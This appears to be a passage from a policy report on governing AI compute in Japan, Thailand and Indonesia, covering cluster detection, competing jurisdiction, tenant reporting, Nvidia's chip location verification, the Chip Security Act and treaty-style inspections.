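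Sastry and colleagues wrote about governments in general and did not claim that the host country gets these advantages. The host country is best placed to observe the building, but the company that holds the chips decides who may use them. Suppliers and cloud companies keep the records needed to count the chips, and the small number of chipmakers mainly helps the United States.

### Finding the cluster

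Sastry and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon announced in 2023 needs more than 25 MW before cooling. A government can find a site that large in the records of its own electricity utilities, and outsiders can often find it too, as Epoch AI did with Oracle's site in Batam. Sastry and colleagues warn that owners could put data centres underground or inside other industrial buildings. KDDI announced its site in Sakai, which occupies part of an old display factory, but an analyst with only aerial photographs might have taken it for a factory.

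Small clusters are much harder to spot. Epoch AI has the most trouble finding sites below about 100 MW, and the 5,000 B200s that Tencent reportedly rents in Osaka need only about 10 MW of IT load. Journalists with industry sources linked that cluster to Tencent. A cluster of 223 B300s, enough to exceed the American limit on renting, needs only about 0.5 MW and could go unnoticed among ordinary servers.

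Power records can hint at what a cluster is doing. In a training run, thousands of chips work in step, so the site draws a high load for weeks, with sharp dips when all the chips pause together. The load at a site that answers users' questions tends to vary with the time of day. An engineer at the utility could probably tell the two apart at a site with a single tenant, but the patterns overlap on a campus with many. Power records also can't distinguish a translation model from one that can plan cyberattacks. Sastry and colleagues concede that finding a data centre does not identify the models inside it. Identifying them would require the owner to monitor and report on its customers' work, which raises privacy concerns.

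### Whose law applies

A state has legal power over a data centre on its territory, but other states may have power over the same site. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) separate three levels of control in *AI Compute Sovereignty*: how much AI computing is located on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own it, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. They examined nine public cloud companies with about 70% of the world market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they counted 225 cloud regions, 132 of which had accelerators. Those 132 were in only 33 countries, 24 of which had infrastructure suitable for training.

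The levels can correspond to different countries for one site. Oracle's Batam cluster is in Indonesia, but its owner and chip supplier are American. KDDI's Sakai cluster is in Japan and Japanese-owned, but its chips come from an American company. The study covers large public clouds, so it leaves out specialists such as Datasection and Siam AI. It also has no level for the tenant, which matters most in the Datasection case.

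Richardson and colleagues apply two principles of international law. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate what happens within its borders. Under the nationality principle, it may also regulate its own citizens and companies abroad. To see how often the two principles give authority to different states, the researchers collected 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects but accounted for 48% of total investment. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of investment was 56%. Projects operated by Chinese companies made up 5% of total investment.

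These are rough estimates. Data collection ended in 2024, investment is used as a proxy for computing power, and the researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, worth 36% of the total. They also count both the company that runs the building and the company that provides the cloud service as operators, and in Batam and Bangkok these are often different businesses. Still, even a much lower figure would undermine the idea that physical location determines who is in charge.

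A legal claim doesn't guarantee control either. Richardson and colleagues argue that the outcome depends on each government's power to enforce its claim, the company's cooperation and agreements between states. The United States and China both have laws that can make their companies hand over data stored abroad. Cloud companies now sell "sovereign" services to governments worried about such laws. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that services from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and others can increase domestic control over computing and data, but often only change how a country depends on foreign suppliers.

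### Learning who uses it and for what

A government that doesn't require reports on tenants has to rely on what companies choose to tell it, which can be little. Malaysia hosts more AI computing than Indonesia, Thailand or Japan is known to host, yet according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its GPUs. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese server maker, confirmed that servers found at a Shanghai data centre had originally gone to a Malaysian customer, but did not name the customer.

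A register of tenants would help, but it could list only an intermediary, such as the one that may stand between Datasection and Tencent. Each entry would need to include the company that ends up using the chips and its ultimate parent.

Officials could estimate the size of a possible training run without seeing the software, because computing power is quantifiable. The total number of calculations is roughly:

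$$\text{operations} = \text{H100e} \times 10^{15} \times \text{share of peak speed achieved} \times \text{seconds}$$

An H100 can do 10<sup>15</sup> 16-bit operations per second, and the Osaka chips are equivalent to about 12,500 H100s. If they ran for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed, they would do about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, four times the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". They would take about 230 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup>, the threshold in the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI. So a cluster with less than 2% of today's frontier-class compute can still train a model that some regulators would want to know about.

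This calculation gives only an upper limit. A tenant could instead spend the same 90 days answering customers' questions, and the cloud company may not know how the tenant is using the chips. The company generally can't inspect the tenant's data or code without breaking its contract, and encryption can prevent it from reading either.

A developer can also split a training run between sites. Google used accelerators in several data centres to train its Gemini Ultra model, which it announced in 2023. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model on up to 112 H100s spread over several continents, though the model was small and far from the frontier. Long-distance training is also slower because the sites have to exchange results. But if a company trained one model at linked sites in Osaka and Bangkok, the Japanese and Thai governments would each see only part of the run. BIS adds linked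 sites together when it applies its rental limit, but neither Japan nor Thailand has a rule for doing so. Sastry and colleagues accept that decentralised training could weaken their claim that AI computing is detectable.

### Stopping a use

A company that runs a cluster can lock a tenant out, but a government needs legal grounds to order it to do so. None of the three host countries has a law against training a particular kind of AI model, so an official who objected to a tenant's work would have to find a breach of some other rule, such as a fire or telecoms regulation.

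Cutting the power also affects every tenant in the building. The host would risk losing the investment, and companies planning other sites would take notice. Ordering the cloud company to lock out one tenant would do much less damage. Malaysia planned something similar after BIS blacklisted Megaspeed, but it knew which company to act against only because the United States had identified it.

An order that arrives after training ends can't recover the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, is a two-terabyte file, which a tenant could copy out of the country in about 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection. The United States gave up one possible remedy in the November 2026 rule, which, according to National Law Review, removed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights and the provision that extended it to some models made abroad.

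Host governments have more power before the chips arrive. Thailand paused 166 projects in September 2026 at little direct cost, and its Board of Investment can attach conditions to tax breaks that investors want. Requiring tenants to identify themselves would be far easier at an empty site than at a running cluster with a five-year contract.

### Two clusters in Osaka

Suppose two clusters are running in Osaka under the laws of early December 2026. An American laboratory uses one, at a site like the 500 MW campus NTT Data is negotiating to build for Anthropic. A Chinese company rents the other from a Japanese GPU cloud, as Tencent reportedly does from Datasection. The table compares what three governments could do about each cluster.

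| Government | American laboratory's cluster | Chinese company's rented cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo can know | The site, its power use and its landlord | The same, though perhaps not the tenant |
| Tokyo can require | Energy reports; a licence to export listed chips | The same |
| Tokyo can stop | Exports of chips; a training run only with a new law | The same |
| Washington can know | What it can legally compel the laboratory to disclose | The tenant and the chips, through licensing and audits |
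| Washington can require | Compliance with American laws that apply abroad | A licence for the rental, possibly with conditions |
| Washington can stop | The laboratory's work, if a law allows it | The rental, by refusing a licence and threatening supplies |
| Beijing can know | Little beyond what is public | What its own company trains |
| Beijing can require | Nothing | Records and compliance with Chinese law |
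| Beijing can stop | Nothing | The company's use of the cluster, but not the cluster itself |

Japan has nearly the same powers over both clusters, although their users answer to rival governments. The AI Promotion Act does not let officials order either user to halt a training run. The Diet could grant that power by law, because Japan has undisputed authority over conduct on its territory. If the government seized or closed a cluster, it would probably have to pay compensation, because the Japanese constitution protects property. For a 500 MW site, that could reach billions of dollars.

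The US government would probably collect more routine information about the Chinese company's cluster than about the American laboratory's. The rental would need an American licence, so the GPU cloud would have to name the tenant. The American laboratory would not need such a licence, and the monthly reports that BIS now collects on American companies' chips do not cover Japan. The US government could request records from the laboratory's head office, but it would need a reason and a legal basis.

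The Chinese government could most easily learn what the rented cluster was training, even though the chips are some 1,800 km from Beijing. It could ask the tenant, which has its headquarters in China and must obey Chinese law. The Japanese government would have the chips on its territory but might not even know the tenant's name. China might or might not use its access to prevent a dangerous training run, but the case shows that a government tends to learn about a model through the company that trains it.

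The US government has the most effective means of ending the rental, but a cloud company willing to leave the business could ignore a licence refusal, and its installed chips would keep working. Japan could physically shut down the cluster, and the United States would presumably press it hard to help.

### Reports by cloud companies

Reports on customers would fill the largest gap in what host governments know. Sastry and colleagues propose that cloud companies check who their customers are and report large amounts of computing to regulators. The American executive order of October 2023 introduced some reporting by requiring companies with large clusters to tell the government where the clusters were and how powerful they were. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

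The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses a narrower form of reporting in export licensing. Under its January 2026 policy, exporters who want an application to sell H200-class chips to China considered case by case must list remote users located in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, or with parent companies there. This check is more intrusive than any Japan applies to a cluster in Osaka, and it concerns chips going to China itself.

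In a simple version, Japan could require GPU clouds to tell METI whenever one customer, together with its affiliates, reserves more than a set number of H100e. Most clouds that sell to foreign tenants now have to collect the ownership information for BIS, so the additional cost would be small. METI would learn who had the capacity to train a large model, though not what they were training.

### Checking where a chip is

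Location checks address smuggling. They are about to become more common through Nvidia's software, Fleet Intelligence, and possibly through the Chip Security Act.

Fleet Intelligence began as a tool for managing data centres. According to Nvidia's technical description, the customer installs a program on each server. The program collects data on temperature, power, errors and use, but cannot change the server's settings. The service can also confirm that the hardware is genuine. The chip signs measurements of its own state with a built-in digital certificate, and Nvidia compares them with the values it expects. This check works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200.

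Nvidia estimates a chip's location from such data and the time a signal takes to reach the chip and return, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Osaka gets a chip's reply within five milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 km, because the signal has to travel both ways. A chip in Shanghai, about 1,350 km away, would take at least about 13 milliseconds to reply. A slow reply doesn't show that a chip is far away, because a nearby chip on a poor connection would also reply slowly. The method can't locate a chip that a smuggler has taken offline, but a missing reply would be a good reason to send someone to look.

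Nvidia's location-tracking software covered more than 100,000 GPUs when the company made it mandatory for GPU clouds based outside the United States, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. Oracle reportedly leases about that many chips to Tencent in one contract. Nvidia will continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery, but it has not disclosed what happens to a company that refuses to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The software only monitors chips, so Nvidia can't use it to switch off one that turns up in the wrong place, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*.

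Tencent's reported cluster in Osaka would pass a location check because its chips are where their owner says they are. Nvidia has therefore separately warned GPU clouds to limit Chinese clients to 49%, according to Morales (2026) in *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. If that means 49% of capacity, it would keep a cloud below the 50% threshold at which BIS applies its older control to a site's main user. But it would not keep a large cloud below 12 million TPP, so following Nvidia's advice would not be enough to comply with the new rule.

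#### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon give location checks a legal basis. The original Chip Security Act of May 2025 would have required location verification on chips before export, starting within 180 days of becoming law, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, but accounts of that version conflict. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that it would not force companies to add location tracking or remote shut-off, and that it would accept some of their existing security practices. Its supporters said in a release that it would require location verification, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

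The latest description of the bill fits a looser requirement. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require "location tracking or inventory monitoring" for advanced chips sent abroad. If that wording survives, a company might be able to comply by keeping good records of its chips. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate banking committee, gave the last approval needed to attach the chip bill to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the chip bill has a good chance of passing, but it was not yet law in early December.

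The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which has provisions against Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centres. Either Act would give information or powers to the US government, so a host government that wanted the location data would have to ask for it or pass its own law.

### Inspections by agreement between states

If neither government trusts a company's description of its cluster, inspectors could check it. BIS already does something similar on a small scale. It sends officers abroad, usually with the host government's cooperation, to check that controlled goods are at the location listed on the licence. An Indonesian or Thai official who joined such a visit would see the same servers and customer records as the BIS officers, and the cooperation could help local companies' licence applications.

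A wider system could borrow from nuclear inspections. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons, including Indonesia, Thailand and Japan, declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and its inspectors check the declarations. Sastry and colleagues compare computing power with uranium and suggest an international register of AI chips. Inspectors could then visit a data centre and check the chips' serial numbers against the register.

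The comparison with uranium fails because an inspector can measure how far uranium has been enriched, but the same accelerator can be used to rank videos or train a dangerous model. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save copies of the weights they are training. A developer would then have to give inspectors a training record consistent with those copies, and inspectors could test it by repeating a short stretch of the calculation. This could expose an undeclared run, but developers would have to trust the system with some of their most valuable secrets, and the chips would need tamper-resistant software that isn't yet in use for this purpose.

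No international agreement of this kind is in force. Japan and the United States could test parts of one at a single site in Osaka, since they are allies and the likely tenant is American. The test would be easier to arrange than an inspection of Tencent's cluster, though Washington would want that inspection more. The test could also be more useful for safety, because the planned American site would have about 70 times the computing power of Tencent's cluster if it were full of Rubin chips.

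### Export control and dangerous training runs

Export control and oversight of dangerous training use some of the same information for different purposes. An export control official wants to know where the chips are and which country's companies use them. A safety regulator wants to know what a model can do, how its developer tests it and whether anyone could steal it. The regulator's questions apply equally to American, Japanese and Chinese developers.

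The table shows what the main existing duties serve.

| Duty | Who gets the information | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks under the November 2026 rule | Suppliers and BIS | Export control |
| Monthly reports on American companies' chips in Indonesia and Thailand | BIS | Export control |
| Fleet Intelligence for GPU clouds based outside the United States | The cloud, for BIS audits | Export control |
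| Energy reports from large sites in Japan | The Japanese government | Energy policy |
| Annual reviews of Noetra's work | METI | Control of public money, with some view of the models |
| Safety plans and incident reports by the largest developers | The public and the state of California | Safety |

The California duty comes from a law that took effect in January 2026. It applies to the developer, so a laboratory covered by the law must comply even if it trains its model in Osaka. No Japanese, Thai or Indonesian agency has an equivalent right to the reports.

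The November rule could prevent some dangerous training, since a company that can't rent enough chips can't train a large model. But apart from an exclusion for systems that rank videos or products, the rental limit depends on the customer's nationality and the number of chips, not on what the software does. A Chinese hospital group that rented 800 H100s in Bangkok to read X-rays would exceed the limit, while a reckless American developer with 800,000 would not.

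Congress is also treating the two subjects separately. On 19 November, the day the chip rule took effect, Representative Lori Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act, a bill to set minimum federal safeguards for powerful models, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). The bill is still a draft, and the chip bills are much closer to becoming law.

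Japan can address safety before its first frontier-scale site exists. Until NTT Data and Anthropic sign their contract for Osaka, officials can offer help with power and permits in return for a promise to report large training runs to the government and let it see the safety tests.
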